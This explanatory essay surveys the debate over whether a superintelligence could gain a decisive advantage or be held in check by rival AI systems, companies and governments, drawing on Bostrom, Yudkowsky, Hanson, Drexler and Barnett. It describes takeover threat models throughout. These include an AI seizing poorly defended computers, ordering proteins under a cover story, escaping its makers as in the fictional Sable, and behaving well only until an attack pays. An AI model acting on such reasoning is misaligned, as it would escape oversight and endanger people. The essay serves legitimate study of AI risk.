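# Would a Superintelligence Be Held in Check by Other Powerful Agents?

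## What it means for one system to dominate the rest

Many arguments that artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe describe a contest between one machine and everybody else. A company builds a system far cleverer than any person, the system pursues something its makers did not intend, and nobody can stop it. Critics mostly doubt the last step. They reply that the machine would arrive among other AI systems nearly as able as itself, and among companies, armies and governments that use those systems, and that these would hold it in check much as states and firms now check one another.

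Who is right depends partly on facts about technology and politics, and partly on what the two sides mean by "far cleverer" and "in check".

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain. The definition compares a system with humans, not with other machines, so a world could contain one superintelligence or many.

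Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe how an early superintelligence might build more advanced versions of itself and cause an intelligence explosion, in which capability grows faster and faster because each improvement speeds up the next. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that the same loop could run through many specialised tools in many laboratories, as people automate one research task after another. AI technology would then improve recursively without any single system improving itself.

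The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) raised the possibility that it might last days rather than years. Writers call a quick takeoff "hard" and a gradual one "soft", though the terms can imply more than speed. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) uses "soft takeoff" to mean a slower, more incremental path that ends in relatively stable machines, which never go through exponential cycles of self-improvement. But a takeoff could be both slow and exponential, so it helps to ask separately how long the transition lasts and whether the growth is self-reinforcing.

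A decisive strategic advantage is a technological or other advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Koichi Takahashi, 2018) gives a test for it: an agent has the advantage when it has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. Even a chess player who has beaten every living opponent does not meet this strict standard, because someone may still find a line of play that the player cannot answer.

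The American monopoly of the atomic bomb in 1945 illustrates the difference. Members of an online reading group argued about it in response to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book. One member thought the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities at once and making more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. If that is right, the United States failed Takahashi's test, however many cities it could destroy. Grace commented that a state might have dominated this way, but that a small group inside the project would have struggled to do so. The people who build a weapon do not necessarily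 control it, and the same is true of an AI system.

The United States did not try, which is why having an advantage and using it need different names. A successful attempt would produce a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. Huge numbers of independent agents could pursue their own goals within it, as citizens do in a liberal state, but they could not overturn the agency at the top.

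A unipolar outcome is a future shaped by one dominant agent, or singleton, while a multipolar outcome is shaped by several agents, none of which can overrule the rest. Takahashi distinguishes two kinds of multipolar outcome. In what he calls the multipolar scenario, a singleton remains technically possible, but treaties or other outside factors halt the growth of AI systems before any of them gains a decisive advantage. This balance depends on people keeping an agreement, and a shift in power or an act of terrorism could still lead to a singleton. In his "ecosystem" scenario, a technical limit on performance prevents any agent from gaining that advantage, and a network of interdependent AI systems emerges.

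### Dominance is relative

Being superintelligent does not by itself make a system dominant in Bostrom's terms. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of his next chapter, lists the six fields in which he says great ability would help an AI system take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Ability in one of these fields counts as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization.

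It follows that only one agent at a time can have a given superpower. Write *a* for the capability of one agent in some field, *b* for the capability of another, and *r* for that of everyone else together. If both agents had the superpower, then *a* would be greater than *b* + *r*, and *b* would be greater than *a* + *r*. Add the two inequalities and the result is that 0 is greater than 2*r*, which is impossible, since *r* cannot be negative. (Nothing stops one agent from having the superpower in hacking while a different one has it in economic production.)

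Drexler thinks the word "superpower" invites confusion, and he adds a second term, "supercapability", for an ability that is enormous by present standards, regardless of what others can do by the time it exists. A superintelligence has supercapabilities more or less by definition. A superpower requires a supercapability that no other agents, alone or together, come close to matching. That situation may not arise, and Drexler thinks people's earlier choices can affect whether it does.

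Suppose a system that specialises in finding and exploiting software flaws has a strength of 50, on an invented scale where all the human specialists of 2014, working together, score 1. In the world of 2014, this system would outweigh all possible opposition by fifty to one, and it would have the hacking superpower. If the same system existed in a later world, it might face twenty other AI systems that each score 45 and look for flaws in order to repair them. With the human specialists still at 1, the opposition would total 901, and the system would no longer have the superpower, even though it was as fast and skilled as before.

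The answer also depends on what the scale measures. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's post, measured productivity. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain to outcompete the rest of the world, and he considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A reader objected that a project need not outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower the part that matters, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others make. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries, and that theft would work only if the project were better at it than the rest of the world. The objection is fair in that world domination does not require most of world output, but the project would still have to outmatch others in military force or theft.

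### What "other agents would constrain it" assumes

The sum of 901 rests on an assumption that the arithmetic hides, which is that the twenty systems all pull in the same direction, against the newcomer, at the right moment. In full, the statement that other agents would constrain a superintelligence consists of four claims:

1. Other agents exist.
2. Their combined capability is comparable to that of the system.
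3. They are willing to oppose it.
4. They can do so in time.

The constraint needs all of them, and any one can fail on its own.

The number of agents depends on how many different goals and controllers there are, rather than on how many machines there are. Suppose that a thousand banks, ministries and power companies each run an AI system as capable as the one everybody fears, that the owners all want to resist it, and that they have years of warning. If every one of those systems shares the feared system's goals, there is still only one agent. Bostrom allows for this case when he says that individuals who converge on the same fundamental values would together count as one agency, and could form a singleton without any conquest. Counting programs can also understate the number of agents. Grace points out that the copies of one AI program might jointly outperform the rest of humanity and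 still confer no decisive advantage, because different parties control the copies and put them to different uses.

Gorillas will promptly fight an intruder, but they aren't capable of holding humans in check, and their fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. Bostrom uses this comparison to suggest where people would stand relative to a machine superintelligence. It is less clear how much weaker opponents can be and still count as "comparable". Takahashi gives a reason to think the leader needs a very large margin. An agent must predict what others will do to outmanoeuvre them, and the computation needed for many prediction problems grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so extra computing power brings only a logarithmic gain. If each further step of foresight takes ten times as much computation, for instance, an agent with ten times its rival's computing power sees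 one step further ahead, and one with a hundred times sees two. Takahashi concludes that slight superiority does not enable an agent to fend off every attack. His argument is about computational complexity in general, though, and a single step of foresight could matter a great deal in some contests.

Agents who could stop a bid for power by acting together may each expect to gain more by helping it. Grace's reading group discussed an example from sixteenth-century Mexico and Peru, where Cortés and Pizarro, each with a few hundred Spaniards, brought down empires of millions. Many local peoples had grievances against their Aztec or Inca rulers and joined the invaders, wrongly assuming that they would keep a favoured position afterwards. European diseases also killed many of the defenders, so these alliances were not the only cause of the conquests. One participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, suggested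 that an AI takeover might similarly look less like robots against humans than like a war between human factions, with an AI system advising one of them and ending up in charge.

Powerful agents may also fail to check an attacker because they act too slowly. Even if the twenty systems that repair software exist, are jointly far stronger than the attacker, and are all working to stop it, they can be too late. They might need a week to find and fix a flaw that lets the attacker do something irreversible in an afternoon. Takahashi describes a more general version of this problem. He expects imbalances between competing agents to even out eventually, but an agent that gains a temporary lead, perhaps by luck, may be able to make it decisive before the others catch up. Biologists call an accident that history makes permanent in this way a "frozen accident".

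The four claims need different kinds of evidence. Evidence that the leading AI companies are only a few months apart is relevant to the first two, but it doesn't show whether the runners-up would oppose the leader or how quickly they would act.

### A world without a ruler need not be a safe one

Even if all four claims hold and no system ever rules the others, people may still fare badly. Two armies commanded by AI systems could be so evenly matched that neither can win, and destroy the country they fight over. Bostrom counts dangerous arms races among the problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. Such races can end in enormous destruction or extinction without any power dominating another. In Takahashi's ecosystem of interdependent machines, no agent is in charge, but people rely on the network so heavily that they cannot shut it down, and its overall behaviour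 may be unpredictable.

A singleton might also treat people well, but people under a bad one would lose the protections that Bostrom describes. When one state among many ruins itself, competitors may overtake it, neighbours may invade or intervene, part of its population may leave, and ideas from better-run places may filter in. A singleton has no outside from which such help could come. These protections are an argument for a world of many powers, but each depends on outsiders who have both the strength and a reason to act, and that reason need not be the welfare of the people inside.

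*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) discusses the further possibility that superintelligences or other powerful beings elsewhere in the cosmos set norms that an AI system built on Earth would have reason to respect. Whether such norms exist is a separate question from whether agents on Earth could restrain that system.

The central dispute has three positions. Bostrom is the best-known defender of the view that one system could pull so far ahead that it escapes every check and decides the future alone. Drexler and others hold that a superintelligence would be one power among many, and that a world that had prepared its defences could keep it within limits. The third view is that many AI systems would exist and none would rule the rest, but their rivalry or cooperation would leave people unprotected.

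## The case that one superintelligence could escape every check

The argument that a single system could become dominant begins with the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes Good's conclusion that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

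Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The idea of such a machine was older. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes a version Good wrote in 1959, and a 1951 remark by Turing that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control.

An intelligence explosion could involve many machines, but Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected them to become one by agreement. They would communicate so much faster than human committees that they could act together as a single machine, and whether to count them as one or several would be a matter of definition. If the first two were American and Russian, he supposed that they would hold a summit conference and decide to connect themselves together. He wanted a single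 machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did most to develop the argument, describe a different route to a single power, in which one competitor gets so far ahead that the others no longer matter.

### From a head start to control of the world

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the leading project's head start over the next one with the length of the takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the leader is three months ahead and its takeoff lasts three weeks, it will finish before any other project begins. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, other projects will be going through their own for most of that time.

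Bostrom estimated the usual lead from six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted. The slower country followed the faster by roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with multiple warheads that can each hit a different target. The median is 20 months. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's summary of the previous chapter, Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one as lasting months or years, while a fast one can take as little as minutes. He therefore thinks it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time and highly likely that several would share a slow one, while either outcome is possible in a moderate takeoff.

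Six cases from one rivalry are weak evidence, and all six required factories, rockets or reactors. Bostrom offers one example closer to software. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. So a lead of a few years is possible even when the secret is mathematical.

Competitors can often shorten a leader's lead by copying its work. Bostrom argues that copying may become harder as the gap widens, because a project that is far behind may not understand the leader's latest results or may lack the technology to use them. The leader may also be able to stop leaks or sabotage its rivals. If the leader is itself an AI system, it has no resentful employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

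Even when two takeoffs overlap, one project can end up far ahead, because a lead of a few months can become a large difference in ability. Bostrom's example is a takeoff that lasts a year. The system takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point after which it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world do together, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, when its rival is only halfway through its own takeoff and still three months from the crossover.

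The example works only if the follower learns little from the leader in the meantime. A member of Grace's reading group asked why a government that could watch a rival closely wouldn't copy the rival's code and run it. Another suggested that the government might take time to conclude that its own approach was losing, or that the code might be specific to the rival's computers. Either could delay the copying, but it is unclear that the delay would last for months. Grace added that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from outside the system, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. If so, the decisive gap would open late, and a rival that copied the leader just before the crossover could prevent it.

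### Why an AI might act where a government would hesitate

The United States never used its atomic monopoly to conquer the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both favoured launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 it offered, in the Baruch Plan, to give up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under the control of an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could be outvoted. Bostrom examines the reasons a human organisation might hold back from world domination and asks whether they would restrain a machine.

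People and states rarely stake everything they have. A government would refuse a bet with a one-in-ten chance of multiplying its territory by ten and a nine-in-ten chance of losing it all, because keeping its own country matters more to it than gaining nine others. An AI system that valued every extra unit of resources equally would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it if the odds were slightly better. People also follow rules that forbid certain acts whatever the gain, and they often settle for a result that is good enough. They also hesitate to seize power because revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. A superintelligence might have no such rules, and might predict the results of seizing power more accurately than people can.

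Human conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and exclude the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five can exclude the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules alone, since anyone who joins the first group could be excluded later. A single unified agent does not face this problem because it has no co-conspirators.

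The last consideration is how much harm conquest would do. Conquest with atomic bombs would have killed enormous numbers of people. A power that could easily disarm every other country without hurting anyone would be much more tempted, as would one that could persuade most of the world's population to disarm voluntarily.

Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence with a large enough advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it. His reasoning is that a machine may lack restraints that hold human groups back, but developers might manage to build some of these in, for instance by giving systems limited goals or firm prohibitions. The point about conspirators also assumes that the AI is a single agent. If it consisted of thousands of copies whose goals had drifted apart, the copies might have to fear one another, as human conspirators do.

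### Yudkowsky on improvement inside a single system

Bostrom's example assumes a burst of growth after the crossover. Yudkowsky had argued for such a burst in blog posts in late 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for a very rapid rise in an AI system's capabilities.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to compound interest. A bond that costs 100 and pays 10 a year pays out 100 over ten years. If an investor instead uses each payment to buy more bonds at the same rate, the gain is about 159, and each year adds more than the one before. Human knowledge already compounds, since discoveries lead to other discoveries, but the brains that make them have stayed much the same. An AI system that rewrote its own algorithms would also improve its ability to make discoveries.

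He thought such a process would either run out quickly or explode. Progress accelerates if each improvement makes possible more than one further improvement of the same size, and dies away if it makes possible less than one. A gentle takeoff would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he considered unlikely. Hanson answered that earlier changes in history had also opened new channels of growth, and that the question was how similar those cases were to this one.

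According to Yudkowsky, a system could go from slow to explosive self-improvement without any new insight. He imagined an AI system on a thousand processors that calculates its planned improvements will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents computers legally, until it has ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the improvements will take five years. Each later improvement also runs on far more hardware, so it is more likely to lead to others. He compared this to a pile of uranium, in which the same reaction dies out or runs away depending on the amount of uranium. He expected another jump when a system matched human researchers at AI theory and could therefore rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own code.

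Yudkowsky gave several reasons why improvements would not spread to everyone, and so why this growth would not lift all AI systems together. Two AI systems that see an apple for the first time will each form their own concept of it, and even if they run identical code, neither can use what the other has learned without a special language for exchanging it. Sharing is harder still between systems with different designs. If one finds a better way to organise its own code, it can use the improvement at once, but would have to translate it before the other could benefit. People could not apply the improvement to themselves, because nobody can rewrite a human brain.

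He also doubted that many specialised AI systems would trade skills and improve collectively, as firms do in an economy. He argued that human-level biological research takes most of the abilities of a whole mind, just as an economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs. He conceded that major abstract insights might be worth selling, and that developers could design closely related systems to share what they learn.

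This part of his case depended on the AI programs of 2008, which mostly learned from scratch. Developers now adapt one trained model to many purposes and train models on the outputs of other models, so much of what one system learns can pass to another. His point about self-modification has held up better, since a company can still keep secret any improvement its system discovers.

Yudkowsky refused to predict the course of a takeoff in numbers, but he named outcomes that his analysis ruled out. One was an AI system that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very clever person and then stops. Another was a system that programmers push steadily past human level without it ever gaining insight into its own workings. He allowed that developers might build a system that does many tasks well but cannot improve itself, and push it smoothly up to average human ability, though he admitted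 that this would be some evidence against his view. Much of the progress since then has looked like that, but it doesn't show what happens once such systems take over AI research.

### The argument as a set of premises

Put together, the case has five premises:

1. An AI system crosses a threshold beyond which its improvements to itself lead to further improvements at an accelerating rate.
2. Most of the gains stay inside that system, or inside the project that runs it.
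3. The gap grows until the system outmatches the rest of the world combined, in at least one field that can decide a conflict.
4. The system has a motive to suppress its rivals.
5. Nobody has an adequate defence, or can build one in time.

If all five are true, the system can make itself a singleton, and its goals determine what happens to everyone else.

The fourth premise is compatible with a wide range of goals, good and bad. A system that wants to cure disease and one that wants to accumulate computers both have reason to prevent a rival from undoing their work. Yudkowsky insisted that a mind more powerful than any other could still be benevolent, and one participant in Grace's reading group argued that even a benevolent system would sabotage a project that was about to produce a dangerous competitor.

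The fifth premise has less support. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI system could order proteins by post from ordinary laboratories, using a plausible cover story. Hanson replied that taking over the world might require more than a few proteins. Yudkowsky answered that ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins, are fairly general molecular factories that can copy themselves. Hanson responded that Yudkowsky was assuming a week-old machine, which had visibly done nothing except order some proteins, would know enough to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Ribosomes make the attack easier to imagine, but that does not show that every defence would fail. The fifth premise is much easier to accept if the third is true, because a system that outmatches everyone in biology or hacking will probably find a way past defences designed by less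 capable minds.

A slow takeoff weakens the third premise most. If progress from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades, rivals will be improving too, and speed alone will not put the leader ahead of all of them combined. More time also gives discoveries a chance to leak and defenders a chance to prepare, which weakens the second and fifth premises without refuting them. The first premise can still hold, because growth that feeds on itself can take decades. The leader would still have a motive to suppress rivals, and that motive may be stronger if competitors are close behind.

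In Grace's discussion, Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to expect AI to spread differently from other technologies. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to defend the third premise for slow takeoffs by analogy with historical cases, but he later called one of his key arguments importantly flawed in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

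### The 2025 version of the argument

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book puts less weight on the race between AI projects and more on how companies make AI systems. It argues that developers cannot choose what goals these systems will end up with, because they train the systems rather than design them piece by piece. It concludes that a superintelligence made by anything like present methods would pursue goals that nobody intended and that had no place for people, and that nobody would be able to stop it.

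The story that illustrates the argument still follows one system, a fictional AI called Sable that escapes its makers' control, but the conclusion does not depend on there being only one. The premises that gains stay local and that one system could outmatch the rest of the world combined explain how one AI could get ahead of other AIs. If every superintelligence has goals that exclude people, they only need to be far ahead of people, not of each other. Five such systems might be evenly matched and agree to divide the world among themselves, and people would have nothing to bargain with.

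Competition is a weaker objection to this version of the argument, but the book's conclusion depends on present methods failing in every system, whereas the older argument needed them to fail only in the one that pulled ahead. If even one of the five systems were loyal to people and about as strong as the others, the others would have to take it into account.

### Would trade pay better than conquest?

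Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, objects to the premise about motive. He argues that even a misaligned AI system that could take over the world would have to compare conquest with working within the law, trading with everyone else and becoming very rich. War uses up resources that could have gone into production, and the attacker might lose. Barnett adds that if people are easy to defeat, they are also no threat, so there is little to gain by defeating them. He puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10 per cent, and thinks it may be significantly more likely in the very long run.

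Suppose, for example, that an AI system has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the world's wealth, and that the winner would take whatever is left. By fighting, the system can expect 56 per cent of today's wealth (0.7 × 0.8) and everyone else can expect 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8). Both sides would do better with a settlement that gave the system 65 per cent and everyone else 35 per cent, because it would avoid the destruction.

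That is a real reason for peace, but the terms would depend on who would win a war. If the system were 99 per cent certain of victory and the fighting would destroy only 1 per cent of the world's wealth, everyone else could expect about 1 per cent of that wealth from a war, so they would do better to accept any offer slightly above that. Bostrom's example of disarmament at the press of a button is the extreme case, in which war would destroy almost nothing. Barnett's objection is therefore strongest against a system that is powerful but not overwhelming, and it gives more reason to expect that people would survive than that they would keep their share of the world's wealth.

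A settlement also has to last. Suppose that another company will finish an equally capable AI system next year, and that the first system's chance of winning a war will then fall from 70 per cent to 30, weakening its bargaining position. It might accept a 65 per cent share today if it could be sure of keeping it, but nobody can make a binding promise on behalf of a system that does not yet exist. It may therefore do better to attack while it is still ahead. People who pose no threat themselves can still build a system that does, so Barnett's point about human weakness gives them less protection than it seems. Governments could reduce the danger by establishing property rights that hold whoever becomes powerful later, or by credibly limiting the construction of rivals, but they would have to convince the system that these arrangements would last.

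The same reasoning can also favour delay, because a system that is improving faster than its rivals raises its chance of a successful attack by waiting. The pressure to attack early is greatest when its lead is temporary, which is more likely in a slow or moderate takeoff with competitors close behind. In the runaway case that Yudkowsky described, the leader could safely trade peacefully for as long as trade helped it grow. Its good behaviour during that time would be very weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

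## The case that a superintelligence would be one power among many

A single system could escape every check only if its gains stayed inside one project, its lead grew until it outmatched everyone else, and nobody had an adequate defence. Writers who expect a world of many powers dispute different parts of this. Robin Hanson argues that gains spread to other projects. Eric Drexler argues that people could build the defence before they need it. Matthew Barnett argues that power almost never becomes concentrated enough for one system to outmatch everyone else, and Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that self-improvement will be too slow to turn a lead of a few months into control of the world. These arguments are largely independent, so refuting one would not refute the rest.

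### Why one workshop rarely outgrows the world

Hanson began his side of the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose founders have found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. They plan to keep the improvements to themselves and use each generation of tools to build the next, until the company's costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often help improve other tools, but the resulting bursts of progress usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

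The person he knew who had come closest to trying it was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He understood the most powerful invention of the century years before almost anyone else, and he had skilled people working on it. Yet the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at making tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

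Hanson doubted that seeing modern software on a trip to the future would have made much difference. To be effective, most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. According to Hanson, the best competitor tends to get far ahead of the rest when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each victory brings resources that help to win the next. The gap narrows when competitors buy from one another, share technical standards or learn one another's secrets. The earliest form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, but the spread of farming and industry was much less one-sided. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

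Yudkowsky accepted the list and agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but he explained the failure differently. A word processor speeds up typing, but most of the work of having ideas happens in the brain, which the software doesn't speed up. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the work by a factor of ten, the 20 per cent gain he hoped for would be 2 per cent. His team also depended on other people's progress. If a group produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses, raising its own productivity by 50 per cent speeds up the total by only half a per cent. Both limits would weaken if the tool were itself a mind, because improvements to it would improve the thinking, and it could take over more and more of the work that outsiders used to do.

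Both explanations fit Engelbart's case, so it doesn't show which is right. The important question is how much of the work behind AI progress a single project could do for itself. Hanson thought futurists habitually overestimate this. They imagine space colonies and automated factories as self-sufficient as a small tribe, although modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, and the traders remain far ahead.

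Yudkowsky replied that how much an owner depends on others varies with the technology. If someone sent a modern computer back to 1950, its owner could not use it to take over the world, because making more computers would require an industry of chip factories. An advanced nanotechnology factory, which could build its own parts and power supply atom by atom, might be enough to take over the world. Present AI companies are closer to the computer's owner than to the nanofactory's. A company that automated all its programmers would still have to buy chips, and its suppliers could refuse to sell or supply its rivals too. But it could keep improving its algorithms with the chips it already had.

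By the end of the debate, Hanson had traced the disagreement to whether a system's "architecture" (its basic design) matters more than its "content" (the many smaller features and knowledge that fill in the design). If content matters most and developers share it, the whole AI sector could grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. If architecture matters most, one team could win through a series of private insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a million-fold (2 to the power of 20), but Hanson thought even that would not be nearly enough to take over the world.

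Hanson's predictions have had mixed results since then. He was right that AI systems would have to inherit much of what people already know, since developers train language models on enormous quantities of human writing. But he also called it pure fantasy to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and he thought well of Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts one at a time. Language models are much closer to the method he dismissed than to Cyc. Any well-funded laboratory can collect similar text, which favours a world of many competitors, but a good general design proved more valuable than he expected.

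Hanson thought history suggested that the transition to AI would take several years, after which the world economy might grow a hundred or a thousand times faster than before. If the economy now doubles about every twenty years, it would then double every one to ten weeks. Like Barnett, he expected the powers in this economy to find deals safer and cheaper than fighting, as long as property rights held. He also warned that rivals who believe a new technology will bring total war can cause one, because each then has to prepare for it. His main scenario involved software copies of human brains, which he thought would spare ordinary humans because exterminating them would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the copies. The copies would lose that reason for restraint if they could confiscate human wealth without endangering their own.

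### Superintelligent services before superintelligent agents

Drexler agrees with Yudkowsky that automated research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but he expects it to produce services first. A translation service, for example, could know as much as any human about history, chemistry and law, because good translation needs such knowledge, and still do nothing except translate. One of the services would be to develop new services, so people could eventually get superintelligent help with nearly any task without building a single superintelligent agent. If somebody later built such an agent and it turned hostile, its opponents would already have comparable abilities.

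He describes how they could use those abilities in four steps. The first is a design contest in which some AI services invent attacks and others invent defences. The simulations would make generous assumptions about what kinds of weapon attackers could build. They would be equally generous about how much equipment defenders would have, because a world that prepares early can give its defence far more than any attacker will have. Ideally the contest would continue until it had covered, at least on paper, nearly every weapon that physics allows. In the second step, governments or other institutions would build the most successful defences, with resources to spare, before a threat appears.

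The third step is surveillance to establish an upper limit on the physical harm that an untrustworthy person, company or machine could do. This may not require reading anyone's messages. For instance, an inspector who knows how much electricity enters a building can work out the largest computer that could be running inside it. In the final step, security services act on this information to prevent attacks. Crude measures might require strict limits on the physical resources anyone could hold, but Drexler expects better-designed ones could be milder.

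This plan does not require a superintelligent agent with human values. It does require the services doing the design work to perform their tasks honestly, and Drexler argues separately that people can prevent them from colluding. It also requires the design contest to find the attacks that a real enemy would find. A superintelligent enemy might think of something new, but the contest would also employ superintelligent attackers, with more resources and an earlier start. That answer is convincing only if the contest starts before the enemy does.

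Computer security shows the promise and limits of such preparation. Drexler points to seL4, an operating system with certain mathematically proven security properties, and calls such guarantees "unhackable". Such a proof rules out whole classes of attack, however clever the attacker. But it covers only the specified properties and assumes that the hardware behaves as described. An attacker can still bribe an engineer or exploit a fault in the chip.

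Drexler also argues that the world's total AI capacity will greatly exceed that of any one system. Developers can train and run the same basic software many times, on different data and for different purposes, so any new system will appear among others of similar ability. He finds it hard to imagine how most of the world's AI capability could end up in one machine. However, the other systems could exceed the leader as a group even if none of them equalled it. A system with 40 per cent of the world's capacity would have less than the others together, but if no other had more than 10 per cent, at least five would have to combine to outmatch it.

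Drexler concedes that if a company uses private, rapidly improving tools to speed up its own research, wide gaps could open between competitors, and a single leader could end up with the strongest capabilities. He adds that the company might still run its AI as thousands of separate tools, so centralisation would not by itself create a unified superintelligent agent. Keeping the tools separate would offer some protection against a takeover by a machine, but much less against a takeover by the people who own them.

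After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler reviewed his predictions. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model could translate, write software and answer medical questions. He still thought services made general agents less valuable, and he noted that developers adapt general models to limited tasks. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected and that people would probably build them. This weakens his defence plan, which relies on a period when the world has superintelligent services but not yet superintelligent agents.

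Drexler expands on how such services could work together in his later essays, which *Framework for a Hypercapable World* summarises. Several AI systems would propose competing plans, others would criticise the plans, and people would choose between them. Specialised systems would then carry out limited tasks while others monitored the results. Drexler compares this to how large institutions already manage projects that no single member fully understands.

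The essays also offer governments a reason to cooperate. AI might expand the world's resources a thousandfold, and the difference between getting half and getting 90 per cent is small compared with such an increase. Suppose a government controls half of today's resources. If it cooperates, it will have half of the larger total. If it races for dominance, winning will give it 90 per cent of that total and losing will leave it with what it has now. If it values each doubling of its resources equally, it should race only when its chance of winning is above 92 per cent, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning. A system that values every extra unit equally, as in Bostrom's example, should race whenever its chance is above about 56 per cent. The prospect of abundance is therefore a stronger reason for restraint for governments than for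 such a system.

### How unequal power usually is

Barnett starts with the distribution of wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses. All three are very unequal and roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few large holders have much of the total. Yet a single holder rarely has more than about 80 per cent of the total. He concludes that, before looking at the details of AI, people should think it unlikely that one system, or one unified group of systems, could easily take over the world.

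Even in a steep hierarchy, the most powerful member can have a modest share of the total power. If the second most powerful of 200 countries had half as much power as the first, the third had a third as much as the first, and so on down to the last, which had one two-hundredth, the first country would have only about 17 per cent of the total.

Companies and countries usually grow by a few per cent a year, so a head start of a few months makes little difference to their relative size. AI systems might grow much faster. A leader might have five rivals, each six months behind, with all six improving at the same rate. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as each rival and has 22 per cent of their combined capability. If it doubles once a month, the leader is 64 times as capable as each rival and has 93 per cent. This is also a problem for Hanson, because in an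 economy that doubles every few weeks, information must leak very quickly to keep competitors close together.

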